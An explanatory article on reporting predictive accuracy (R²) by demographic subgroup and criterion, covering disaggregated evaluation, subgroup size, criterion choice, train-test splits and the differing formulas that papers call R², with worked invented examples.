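# Reporting predictive accuracy by demographic subgroup and criterion: what differences in R² show

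## What a table of R² by group and criterion contains

A predictive model estimates one thing about a person from other information, such as the length of a hospital stay from patient records or a questionnaire score from an essay. Its errors may be larger for some groups of people than for others, and it may predict one outcome well and another badly. Evaluators therefore often score a model separately for each group on each outcome and present the results in a table. When the outcome is a number, a common score is R² (read "R squared"), which compares the model's errors with the errors from always predicting the average.

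### Criteria, test data, subgroups and cells

The columns of such a table are criteria. A criterion is an outcome that the model predicts and is scored against, such as a wellbeing score or a job-performance rating. The term comes from work psychology. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, describes a criterion as an outside measurement that serves as a standard, and lists absenteeism, staff turnover and job performance among the most common. A model or family of models may have several criteria. *FACET* (Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues, 2026) estimated five personality traits from transcripts of life-story interviews with people aged 55 to 64 from the St. Louis area. A questionnaire supplied the true score on each trait, so the study had five criteria.

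Evaluators score models on test data, which come from people whose data the model's builders did not use. A flexible model can overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns in the data it was built on, and its errors are then smaller for the people in those data than for new people. Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere (2023), in *The out-of-sample R²*, call prediction for unseen cases "the acid test of predictive models". Arumugam and colleagues held back 266 of their 1,332 people for testing.

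Each row is a subgroup, made up of the people in the test data who share one demographic attribute (women, say) or a combination of several (women over 80). Each cell holds the score for one subgroup on one criterion. To fill the cells, evaluators split the test data by group and calculate the score separately for each group. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) call this the standard approach in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*.

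*Modeling Short-Term Symptom Changes and Behavioral Subtypes of Depression and Anxiety*, a study using smartphone data, includes a small table with this layout. It splits 95 participants at the median age of 27 and reports results for two models, one for a clinical anxiety scale and one for a clinical depression scale, giving four cells. The models sorted people into classes, so the cells contain accuracy, the share of people classified correctly, instead of R². For anxiety, accuracy was 50 percent among younger participants and 70 percent among older ones; for depression, it was 64 and 71 percent. These gaps could be due to chance, since each group had fewer than 50 people. By the paper's own test, if accuracy did not really differ by age, a gap as wide as the one observed would arise about 12 percent of the time for anxiety and 61 percent of the time for depression.

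### How R² turns errors into a score

Calculating R² for a cell requires two averages. The first is the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between the true and predicted scores of the people in the cell. If a person's true wellbeing score is 70 and the model predicts 62, that person contributes 8² = 64 to the average. Squaring stops errors in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large errors disproportionately more weight. The square root of the MSE, the RMSE, is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the criterion.

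An MSE on its own is hard to judge, because, as Hawinkel and colleagues point out, it depends both on the unit of measurement and on how much the outcomes vary. An RMSE of 8 points would be poor if everybody's true score lay within 5 points of the average, and quite good if the scores ran from 0 to 100 with people at both ends. So there is a second average, the outcome variance: the mean squared distance between the true scores in the group and that group's own mean. It is also the MSE of a person who ignored all the information about individuals and guessed the group's mean for everyone. R² sets one against the other:

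R² = 1 − MSE ÷ outcome variance

If a group's wellbeing scores have a variance of 100 and a model's MSE for that group is 60, then R² = 1 − 60/100 = 0.40. The model's squared error is 40 percent lower than the error from guessing the group's mean. RMSE falls by a smaller proportion, from 10 points (the square root of 100) to about 7.7.

An R² of 1 means that every prediction was exactly right. At 0 the model does no better than guessing the group's mean. Below 0 it does worse: had the MSE in the example been 150, R² would have been −0.50. There is no lower limit, because predictions can miss by any amount. (Several other calculations go by the name of R², and they can give different values for the same predictions.)

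Negative R² values occur in ordinary research. Tipton (2026), in *Designing for Prediction*, analysed the design of a published study that predicted personality from smartphone behaviour, and found that ordinary least-squares regression could not be expected to beat the sample mean on new people. Ridge regression, which shrinks the model's coefficients towards zero, could be expected to do so. One of the older methods that Arumugam and colleagues compared with their own had a negative R² on all five traits.

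Their own model did better, though very unevenly. Its R² was 0.328 for openness, 0.180 for conscientiousness, 0.154 for extraversion, 0.065 for agreeableness and 0.008 for neuroticism. The RMSEs, on a scale from 0 to 192, put the traits in a different order. Agreeableness had the smallest error, 13.2 points against 14.8 for openness, because people's true scores varied less on that trait. The R² and RMSE figures together imply that guessing the mean for everyone would have given an RMSE of about 13.7 points for agreeableness and 18.0 for openness.

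### Why one overall figure is not enough

Those five values are for all 266 people together, and an overall value can hide large differences between groups. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the test data contain 90 people from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about everyone in A and wrong about everyone in B has an overall accuracy of 90 percent.

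R² can behave in the same way, though less dramatically. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) describes a model that predicts, among other things, the course of a patient's disease, with an R² of 0.380 across all patients. The R² was 0.438 for patients with at least the median years of education and 0.299 for those with fewer. A doctor whose patients mostly left school early would expect too much of the model if they relied on the overall figure.

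Disaggregated evaluation means measuring and reporting a model's performance separately for different groups of people. The idea predates machine learning researchers' interest in it. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require drug companies to break down clinical trial results by groups such as age, race and gender, and from the early 2000s engineers scored face-recognition systems by the same three categories.

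*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of face analysis, made the practice of reporting accuracy by subgroup famous. It tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a photographed face as male or female. Existing collections of test photographs consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, with a far more even mix of gender and skin type. The programs' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9 to 93.7 percent. Their error rates ranged from 20.8 to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

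Splitting the faces by gender alone, or by skin type alone, would have shown only part of the disparity. IBM's program was wrong about 20.3 percent of women, 22.4 percent of darker-skinned people, and 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but accounted for more than 60 percent of each program's errors. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained this, so Buolamwini and Gebru examined South Africa alone, where the pictures were consistent and the members had a wide range of skin types. They found much the same pattern.

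Later the same year Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that anyone who releases a model should publish a page or two of documentation with it, including results for individual groups and for combinations of groups. They already used the phrase "disaggregated evaluation", although Herlihy and colleagues credit it to the 2021 paper by Barocas and colleagues. The 2021 paper sets out the many decisions that go into such an evaluation. These include its purpose, who will carry it out and when, whether to test a whole system or one component, and whether to test it in a laboratory or in real use. They also include the choice of groups, other factors that might affect performance, the source of the data, the measure of performance, the statistical analysis and how much to make public.

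Some of these decisions change the results. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known evaluations as exploratory, meaning that they can reveal a possible problem but were not designed to settle whether it exists. Their examples are mostly face-analysis systems, and the measures mostly error rates, but the same decisions arise when the predictions are numbers and the measure is R².

### An invented example

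Suppose that a model reads a written interview and predicts two scores for the person who wrote it. One is a wellbeing score, the other a supervisor's rating of the person's work. The evaluators test the model on 300 people: 160 women, 133 men, 5 non-binary people and 2 people who described their gender another way. The model, the people and the figures are all invented. The evaluators calculate R² for each group on each criterion and get this:

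| Subgroup | People | Wellbeing R² | Job-rating R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 160 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Men | 133 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| Non-binary people | 5 | −0.68 | 0.62 |
| People who described their gender another way | 2 | −8 | 0.91 |

A table with four subgroups and two criteria has eight cells. Among women, the model's squared error is 60 percent of what guessing the women's mean would produce on wellbeing (R² = 0.40) and 91 percent on job ratings (R² = 0.09). In the subgroup of two people, an R² of −8 on wellbeing means that the MSE is nine times the outcome variance, so the model did far worse than guessing their average would have. Their R² of 0.91 on job ratings means that the squared error was only 9 percent of the variance.

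Groups as small as those in the last two rows are common in practice, even when the test data are large. Herlihy and colleagues worked with records of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Evaluators often leave such groups out or combine them into an "other" category. The invented table includes them, and their two values are among the most striking in it, largely because the groups are so small.

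Tables like this one are now so common that Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, call the practice ubiquitous, and they warn that uncritical use of it can mislead the people who rely on it. Somebody who read the invented table in a hurry would probably come away with most of the following conclusions, each of which rests on nothing more than eight values and four head counts:

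1. The model makes larger errors about men's wellbeing than about women's, since R² is 0.25 for men and 0.40 for women, and it is therefore unfair to men.
2. For non-binary people and for people who described their gender another way, the wellbeing predictions are worse than useless.
3. On job ratings the model is about equally accurate for women and men, with men very slightly better served.
4. The model is excellent at predicting the job ratings of the two smallest groups, and best of all for the group of two.
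5. For women and men, who make up nearly all of the test data, a written interview contains more information about wellbeing than about performance at work.
6. An employer could safely use the job-rating predictions for the seven people in the last two rows, and should think twice about using them for the other 293.

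## Choosing the groups, the criteria and the test data

The invented table has four rows because the evaluators grouped people by gender, and two columns because they scored two outcomes. They could have grouped the same 300 people by age, or by age and gender together, and they could have scored sales figures instead of supervisors' ratings. Evaluators make these choices before they calculate anything, and the choices limit what readers can learn from the table.

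### Which attributes, and how to establish who belongs where

Barocas and colleagues start from the purpose of the evaluation. To determine whether a particular gap exists, evaluators need a hypothesis stated beforehand, roughly equal numbers of people in each group, and some control over other factors that might affect performance. That is feasible for a few groups at most. Evaluators who are only looking for possible problems can compare more groups.

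Most well-known evaluations concentrate on groups that already face disadvantage, because a model that serves them badly adds to an existing injustice. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated research participants, recommends choosing the groups based on the decision the results will inform rather than the data. For example, a firm that wants to use the interview model on job applicants of all ages has reason to compare age groups, whatever the test data look like.

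Groups can be defined by social categories, such as race and gender, or by visible traits, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type, which avoids having to decide who counts as Black in both Senegal and Finland. But skin type supports only indirect conclusions about race, which is often what people want to know about. Visible traits also lack ready-made boundaries. For example, Barocas and colleagues ask how short hair must be to count as short.

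Evaluators can get a person's group from official records, ask the person, or guess from clues such as a name or photograph. Asking is best where records may be wrong, for instance about people who do not identify with the gender on their birth certificate. Guessing takes little effort and may be the only option with old data, but it imposes labels on people who never agreed to them, and some of the labels will be wrong. Wrong labels usually make a real gap look smaller than it is, because putting some men in the women's row and some women in the men's makes the two rows more alike.

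### Single or combined, coarse or fine

Barocas and colleagues recommend reporting results for both single attributes and combinations of them, because results for single attributes can hide differences between combined groups, as *Gender Shades* famously showed. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) also found this when it tested predictions of which hospital patients would die. Results for single attributes hid large differences between its 30 combined groups, even among those with at least 100 patients. But the groups ranged from 9 to 817 patients, half had fewer than 46, and the most extreme results came partly from the smallest.

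American health records often put Indian and Chinese patients together as "Asian". In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) divided the patients in 418,000 emergency department visits into 26 finer groups. Differences in risk score performance within a broad category were often larger than those between broad categories (Medical Xpress, 2023).

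*Challenging Data Aggregation Practices* (2025), a study of physics students, argues for collecting detailed identity data because evaluators can merge fine categories later but cannot split a broad one such as "Asian". It also warns that finer categories have smaller samples, which make the results less certain.

Age and income have no natural categories, so evaluators have to choose where to divide them. The smartphone study of anxiety and depression split age at its median, 27, which put 28-year-olds in the same group as the oldest participants. A model that predicted poorly only for people over 60 could have passed that test. One precaution is to try several divisions of the same people and compare the R² of the worst-served group under each, as *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) did.

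### How the cells multiply

Combining 2 genders, 4 ethnic groups and 3 age bands gives 24 subgroups, and scoring each subgroup on 10 criteria gives 240 cells. With 1,000 people in the test data, the average subgroup has about 42.

Averages flatter the small groups, though. Each ethnic group contains six subgroups (two genders times three age bands), and if the smallest ethnic group is 3 percent of the sample, it has 30 people to spread over its six. The other percentages in this table are invented:

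| Ethnic group | Share of sample | People | People per subgroup, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 60% | 600 | 100 |
| Second | 25% | 250 | about 42 |
| Third | 12% | 120 | 20 |
| Smallest | 3% | 30 | 5 |

Some subgroups will probably have fewer than five people, because people are not spread evenly across them. If a fifth of the smallest ethnic group are in the oldest age band, that is six people, perhaps three women and three men.

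Adding criteria does not reduce the number of people per cell in this way. If every participant has a true score on all ten criteria, the same five people supply the data for all ten cells in their group's row, so one unusual person can distort the whole row.

Each added attribute multiplies the number of subgroups, leaving fewer people in each on average. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey with 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation, which makes 2,520 groups, and finds no clear point at which to stop dividing. In the invented example, adding the four ethnic groups and three age bands to the four gender groups would create 48 subgroups for 300 people. The five non-binary people could fill at most five of the twelve non-binary subgroups.

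### Finding enough people

Barocas and colleagues describe four sources of test data. Reusing an existing dataset is quick and cheap, but it may include few people from the groups of interest. Darker-skinned women made up 7.4 percent of one standard collection of face photographs and 4.4 percent of another. Evaluators can also gather data from the web, where they can pick sources with the right mix of people but rarely have those people's consent. Records from the system's actual use reflect the people it serves, so groups that are scarce among those people are scarce in the data too. Collecting new data directly from participants is the most expensive option, but evaluators can ask participants about their group, ask for their consent, and pay them.

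Evaluators have much control over the size of each cell only when they collect the data directly. Suppose they want 50 people in each of the smallest ethnic group's six subgroups, or 300 in all. If they recruit at random, they need about 10,000 participants to find them. They can instead set a target for each group in advance and recruit until they reach it, which is called stratified sampling.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, did this on a large scale. All three work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. In their project, HUMAINE, 23,404 people in the United States and Britain chatted with two anonymous language models at once and chose the better one. The project measured preferences rather than prediction errors, but the recruitment problem is the same. They set up 22 groups (strata): three age bands and four ethnic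 groups in each country, three political affiliations in the United States and five in Britain. Each stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. A young Hispanic Democrat could take part three times, once for each stratum.

Balanced recruitment provides enough data to analyse small groups, but the sample no longer resembles the population. Petrova and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each group's results by its share in the census before calculating an overall ranking. Stratifying the sample was worthwhile because language models ranked differently within groups than they did overall. The average difference was 2.8 places within an age band, 1.3 within an ethnic group and 1.5 within a political group.

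Each of the 22 strata is defined by a single attribute within one country. Crossing age, ethnicity and politics would have produced 36 groups in the United States and 60 in Britain, and some of them, such as Black supporters of Reform UK aged 55 or over, would have been very hard to fill. The analysis adds together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it cannot detect a preference found only among people with a particular combination of these attributes. The project also did not recruit by gender, which Petrova and colleagues leave to future work.

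Participants received £9 an hour, and a session typically took about 15 minutes. Pay alone came to roughly £50,000, even if everybody took part only once. Filling the cells for a small community also means approaching a large share of its members, perhaps repeatedly. Barocas and colleagues regard this extra burden on disadvantaged people as an injustice in itself. Some people may not want the evaluation at all, because a dataset that records who belongs to which group could be used to harm them. Publishing the results can also reveal personal information. If a report gives the average wellbeing score of the two people in the last row of the invented table, either of them can work out the other's score.

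### When the criterion is a poor stand-in

A model can predict its criterion accurately for every group and still disadvantage one of them if the criterion is the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an American health-care algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Patients with risk scores in the top 3 percent qualified automatically, and the hospital referred others above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration. The programme was meant for people with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year.

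Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Black and White patients with similar risk scores went on to have similar average costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, and in the top 5 percent they were $35,541 and $34,059. Evaluators who tested the algorithm on cost, its own criterion, would have found little wrong.

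Checking the scores against patients' health would have revealed a large racial disparity. At the score that gave automatic entry to the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions, probably in part because they had poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. An algorithm that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. The manufacturer had left race out of the algorithm's inputs, but this did not prevent the disparity. In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of those who qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

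They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of patients ranked by predicted total cost, 21.0 percent when the model predicted avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The models differed much less in predictive accuracy. The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It also found that an index combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced one measure of bias by 84 percent.

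A count of chronic conditions is also an imperfect criterion, because patients must see a doctor to be diagnosed. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examines a model that uses a doctor's diagnosis as a stand-in for having diabetes and underestimates the risk for everyone, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If diagnoses were missed in the same way at Obermeyer's hospital, the true gap in health was wider than the gap in counts. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings, which do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same risk score.

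The job ratings in the invented example invite the same doubt. Obermeyer and colleagues mention supervisors' ratings among the outcomes that racial and gender bias can affect. If supervisors rate women lower than their work deserves, a model that reproduces the ratings exactly will have an R² of 1 for women and will pass the unfairness on. No calculation on the ratings alone can detect this. Evaluators need a second criterion nearer to the real goal, such as a measure of the work produced, or some other evidence that a rating of 70 means the same for a woman as for a man. (Random noise in the ratings is a separate problem, and lowers R² even when the criterion is the right one.)

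### Keeping each person on one side of the split

When each person supplies several records, a random split of the records does not keep the test data separate, because the same people appear in both the training and test sets. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two healthy people, who walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease, who walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Walking speed is a poor guide to who is ill, and a model tested on a person who was not in its training data would be right about half the time. But if there are ten recordings of each person and the model is trained on nine, it can learn that anyone who walks at exactly 0.4 is healthy, and it will score 100 percent by recognising individuals. Almost half of the studies reviewed in the paper, all of which used phones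 or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, had split their data by record.

Mousavi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, measured how the split between training and test data affected predictions of systolic and diastolic pressure, for men and women separately. They used 30-second heart recordings from 7,412 people. When they kept all of a person's recordings in either the training or the test data, the correlation between predicted and actual pressure was between 0.29 and 0.38, and the models did little better than guessing the average. When they split the recordings at random, the correlation rose to between 0.56 and 0.65. The second test used every recording and the first used at most six per person, which may explain part of the rise.

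The faulty split also reversed the comparison between the sexes. When no person's recordings appeared in both the training and test data, the correlation for systolic pressure was higher for women (0.35) than for men (0.29). When the recordings were mixed, it was slightly higher for men (0.59) than for women (0.58). Men supplied about 19 recordings each and women about 11, so the models probably had more opportunity to learn the individual men. A faulty split can therefore put subgroups in the wrong order in a table of results.

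An exception is a model meant to make later predictions for people already in its training data, such as next month's symptoms for an existing patient. The right test is then to train the model on their earlier records and score it on their later ones.

### Fixing the list before seeing any results

Most of the choices so far have several defensible answers, and each gives a somewhat different table. Evaluators who try a few before settling on one can easily end up with the version that suits them best, without intending to. They can guard against this by writing down the groups, their boundaries, the criteria and the metrics before calculating anything. For numerical predictions it makes sense to name both R² and RMSE, since they can rank groups differently. Barocas and colleagues also suggest considering how readers will interpret a metric, since a doubling of the error rate from 1 to 2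 percent is easy to overlook when the report gives it as a fall in accuracy from 99 to 98 percent.

The list should include a minimum group size. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit of models that predict disease, shows why. Its plan specified significance tests for 15 single attributes. It also named three combinations of attributes, but specified no tests for them because it set no minimum cell size. The combinations produced the largest gaps in the audit. For race combined with type of insurance, the gap in error rates averaged 0.703, compared with 0.274 for race alone. But the smallest cells held only 30 to 45 patients, so the audit could describe these gaps but not claim them as findings.

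Researchers can fix the list of subgroups in advance and still explore others. The software toolbox *meval* (2025), for example, ranks subgroups by the size of the gap and the strength of the evidence for it, then displays the most "interesting" ones. A gap found this way is a reason to test a new set of people, with that subgroup on the list from the start.

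## Calculating R² for one group

The evaluators of the invented interview model have decided to report R², but they still have to choose which R², because papers use the name for several different numbers. *Computing R2/Evils of R2* (Williams, 2015), a set of teaching notes from the University of Notre Dame, lists seven formulas for it. They agree wherever they apply, but only because they all describe a linear regression scored on the data it was fitted to. When a model is scored on new people, formulas that look interchangeable can give very different answers.

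### Four numbers that papers call R²

| Version | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 1 − MSE ÷ the group's own outcome variance | How much smaller is the squared error than if one guessed the group's mean for everybody? |
| Squared correlation (r²) | the correlation between predicted and true scores, squared | How closely do the predictions follow the true scores, ignoring errors of level and scale? |
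| Shared-denominator R² | 1 − MSE ÷ one outcome variance used for every group | Which group has the smaller squared errors? |
| Partial R² | 1 − MSE with a predictor ÷ MSE without it | How much of the error that the other predictors leave does this one remove? |

The invented table in the opening section uses the top row. Its R² of 0.40 for women's wellbeing again comes from a variance of 100 and an MSE of 60.

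The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the points lie to a straight line on a plot of true scores against predictions. Because any straight line counts, r would not change if the model added 20 points to every woman's prediction or halved every prediction. Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, concluded from a study of weather models that a squared correlation measures potential rather than actual skill. For a given group, r² is the R² that the model would reach if someone first corrected the level and scale of its predictions for that group. Squaring also discards the sign, so a model that tends to rank people backwards, with r = −0.6, has the same r² as one with r = 0.6.

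In the shared-denominator version, evaluators divide every group's MSE by the same variance, often that of the whole test set. If that variance were 90, the women would score 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. This score no longer measures how much better the model does than guessing the women's mean. Because the denominator is the same for every group, the group with the smaller MSE always scores higher, which need not happen when each group has its own denominator.

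Partial R² is the share of a simpler model's error that added predictors remove. Suppose a model using only age and education predicts the women's wellbeing with an MSE of 80, and adding the interview lowers it to 60. The interview's partial R² is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Adding the interview also raises R² from 0.20 to 0.40, and some papers report that difference, 0.20, as the "incremental" R². Genetic studies often give one of these two numbers for a score built from DNA, since age and sex already predict many traits. Neither number is comparable to an ordinary R², so they don't belong in the same column of a table.

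*Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models under Demographic Parity Constraint* (Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, 2025) contains two more versions of R². One is the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the true scores. It equals R² for a least-squares regression on the data used to fit it, but on new data it doesn't measure accuracy, because random numbers that vary as much as the true scores would get a perfect 1. The other, which the paper uses for individual groups, is 1 minus the variance of the errors divided by the outcome variance. This is nearly the same as the top row of the table, but the variance of the errors measures how much the errors differ from one another, so if the model predicts exactly 20 points too high for every member of a group, it also gives a perfect 1.

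### From the squared correlation to R²

An exact formula connects R² with r² through two other quantities for the group. The spread ratio, s, is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by the standard deviation of the true scores. The mean shift, d, is the difference between the mean prediction and the mean true score, measured in standard deviations of the true scores.

The derivation takes four steps.

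1. The average of any set of squared numbers equals their variance plus the square of their mean. Applied to the errors, this gives MSE = variance of the errors + (mean shift in points)².
2. An error is the difference between a prediction and a true score, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the correlation times the two standard deviations.
3. Dividing everything by the outcome variance turns this into MSE ÷ outcome variance = 1 + s² − 2rs + d².
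4. R² is 1 minus that, or 2rs − s² − d². Since 2rs − s² is the same as r² − (r − s)², the result is:

R² = r² − (r − s)² − d²

If a group has r = 0.6 and s = 0.6, and its true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its predictions have a standard deviation of 6 points. With no mean shift, R² = 0.36 − 0 − 0 = 0.36, the same as the squared correlation. If every prediction is then lowered by 5 points, half a standard deviation of the true scores, R² falls to 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11. The squared correlation is still 0.36, so a paper that reported r² would show no change.

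Both subtracted terms are squares, so R² cannot exceed r² if evaluators use the group's own mean and variance. A mean shift larger than r standard deviations makes R² negative, however well the model ranks people. In the example, a shift of 8 points would give an R² of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28.

The middle term is zero when s equals r, so the predictions with the best R² vary less than the true scores do. In hydrology, where R² is called the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, models of river flow are often tuned to another score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency. It combines the same three ingredients but is highest when the predictions have the same mean and spread as the true values. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) proved in *Kling-Gupta linear regression* that no linear regression can maximise both scores. Ordinary least squares produces the narrower predictions, and tuning to the Kling–Gupta efficiency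 stretches them until their variance matches the data, without changing the correlation. For r = 0.6, the stretching raises the Kling–Gupta efficiency from 0.43 to 0.60 and lowers R² from 0.36 to 0.20. When the means and spreads match, R² = 2r − 1, so a model needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat guessing the mean.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the three-part formula in 1988, and climpred, a software package for checking climate predictions, still calculates it term by term. According to *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026), the economists Mincer and Zarnowitz had already split the squared error into a mean, a slope and a residual component in 1969. Dividing these components by the outcome variance gives d², (r − s)² and 1 − r².

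On the data used to fit a least squares regression, R² equals the squared correlation. Tipton traces this to the equations that define least squares, which make the errors average zero and leave them uncorrelated with the predictions. In the terms used here, d = 0 and s = r, but neither has to hold for new people. An overfitted model's predictions vary too much, so the squared correlation overstates its accuracy. Under Tipton's formulas, a regression expected to do only as well as the sample mean has an expected R² of 0, but its expected squared correlation is about half the share of variance that the predictors explain in the population. If that share were 20 percent, a study could report a correlation of about 0.32 from a model no better than the mean. For ridge regression with a suitable amount of shrinkage, R² and the squared correlation are nearly equal.

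R² and the squared correlation between predicted and observed scores (r²) may differ within a subgroup even when they are equal for the whole sample. The errors of a regression fitted to the whole sample average zero overall, but in a sample with equal numbers of men and women, its predictions can still average 4 points too high for men and 4 points too low for women. A subgroup's R² can therefore fall well below its r², or below zero, even in the training data.

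### Why the overall R² is not an average of the groups' R²

Suppose a test set contains two groups of equal size. The true scores average 40 in one group and 60 in the other, with a variance of 100 in each. A model predicts 40 for every member of the lower group and 60 for every member of the higher one, so its predictions do not distinguish between members of the same group.

The model's MSE is 100 in each group and overall. The outcome variance within each group is also 100, so R² is 0 in each group. Across the whole test set, the outcome variance is 200, of which 100 comes from differences between people within a group and 100 from each group's mean lying 10 points from the overall mean of 50. The overall R² is therefore 1 − 100/200 = 0.50. Reporting only this figure would suggest a useful model, even though the model does not help in choosing between two members of the same group.

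Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, described the same problem in meteorology. They imagined a planet with two small islands where nobody can forecast the weather, so a forecaster can do no better than draw a temperature at random from the island's usual range. They simulated 40,000 days on each island and scored the forecasts of whether the temperature would be above zero. When they pooled the islands, the forecasts appeared skilful by the standard scores, and the apparent skill grew as they set the islands' average temperatures further apart. When the averages were very different, the random forecasts scored as nearly perfect. Hamill and Juras advise analysing each climate separately. For people who still want one number, they suggest scoring each climate against its own baseline and averaging the results, weighted by sample size. In the example with means of 40 and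 60, that average is 0.

Richling, Grieger and Rust (2025) show how to combine the groups' scores in *Decomposition of skill scores for conditional verification*. They multiply each group's score by the group's share of the data and by the ratio of the baseline's error in that group to its error overall, then add up the results. In one of their invented cases, two subsets of equal size have scores of 0.15 and 0.08, and the overall score is 0.09 because the baseline's squared error is about ten times larger in the second subset. Halving the model's error in the first subset raises that subset's score to 0.58 but the overall score only to 0.13. Halving it in the second subset raises the overall score to 0.51.

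For this sum to work, the group scores must use the same baseline as the overall R², which is the overall mean. Guessing 50 for everyone gives a squared error of 200 in each of the two groups, so each group scores 0.50 and the average matches the overall R² of 0.50. These scores credit the model for predicting the difference between the groups, whereas the zeros, calculated from each group's own mean, do not.

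Tierny and colleagues compare the overall R² with what they call the group-weighted R², the average of the groups' scores weighted by group size. They prove that the two are equal if a linear model does not use group membership, membership has no link with the outcome once one knows the other predictors, and those predictors are distributed identically in every group. Real groups rarely meet all three conditions. When the variances of the outcomes and of the errors are the same in every group, their formula for the gap is:

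group-weighted R² − overall R² = (W × B′ − W′ × B) ÷ (W × (W + B))

Here W is the outcome variance within groups and B is the variance between the group means, while W′ and B′ are the same quantities for the model's errors. For the model that predicts only the group mean, W, B and W′ are all 100 and B′ is 0. The result is −10,000 ÷ 20,000 = −0.50, which equals the R² within groups (0) minus the overall R² (0.50).

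They also state that the two scores can be equal only under those three conditions. That is too strong, because their own formula gives a gap of zero whenever W × B′ equals W′ × B. Two groups can therefore have equal scores without being alike.

A larger problem is that their group scores use the variance of the errors, which leaves out the mean shift. A second model for the same two groups could have r = 0.6 and s = 0.6 within each group but centre its predictions for both groups on 50. It would then predict, on average, 10 points too high for the lower group and 10 too low for the higher one.

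| Model | Overall R² | R² in each group | Group-weighted R² (Tierny and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts only the group's mean | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks people within groups, centres both on 50 | 0.18 | −0.64 | 0.36 |

Each of the three columns is correct for a different purpose. The group-weighted score of 0.36 suits someone who only wants to rank people within a group, or who plans to correct the mean shift. Anyone who plans to use the predictions without adjustment needs the score of −0.64.

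### Which mean, which variance

The baseline in R² guesses the same number for everyone, and evaluators can use the mean of the group, the whole test set or the training data. Suppose a group has an outcome variance of 100 and the model's MSE on it is 60. If the baseline guesses the group's own mean, its MSE is 100, and guessing any other number adds the square of that number's distance from the group's mean. If the test set's mean is 5 points away and the training data's mean is 10 points away, the baseline's MSE rises to 125 and 200 respectively. The group's R² is therefore 0.40 with its own mean, 0.52 with the test set's mean and 0.70 with the training data's mean.

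| Source of the guess | Baseline's squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own mean | 100 | 0.40 |
| The mean of the whole test set | 125 | 0.52 |
| The mean of the training data | 200 | 0.70 |

All three rows use the same model, people and predictions. Using the training mean as the baseline raises R² most for groups unlike the training data, because that mean predicts their outcomes poorly. In a table that compares groups, a model can therefore appear most accurate for the people least like those it was trained on.

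The training mean still has an advantage as a baseline, because somebody could have guessed it before seeing any test scores, whereas the group's own mean comes from the scores it is supposed to predict. Hawinkel and colleagues define R² on new data as a comparison with a model that guesses the average of the data it was built on. Because an average taken from a few people is uncertain, they enlarge the baseline's error. They divide the sum of squared distances from the mean by n − 1, where n is the number of people, and multiply the result by (n + 1)/n. In the invented table, this correction would barely change the R² of 0.40 for the 160 women. For the five non-binary people, it would enlarge the baseline's error by half and move the wellbeing R² from −0.68 to −0.12.

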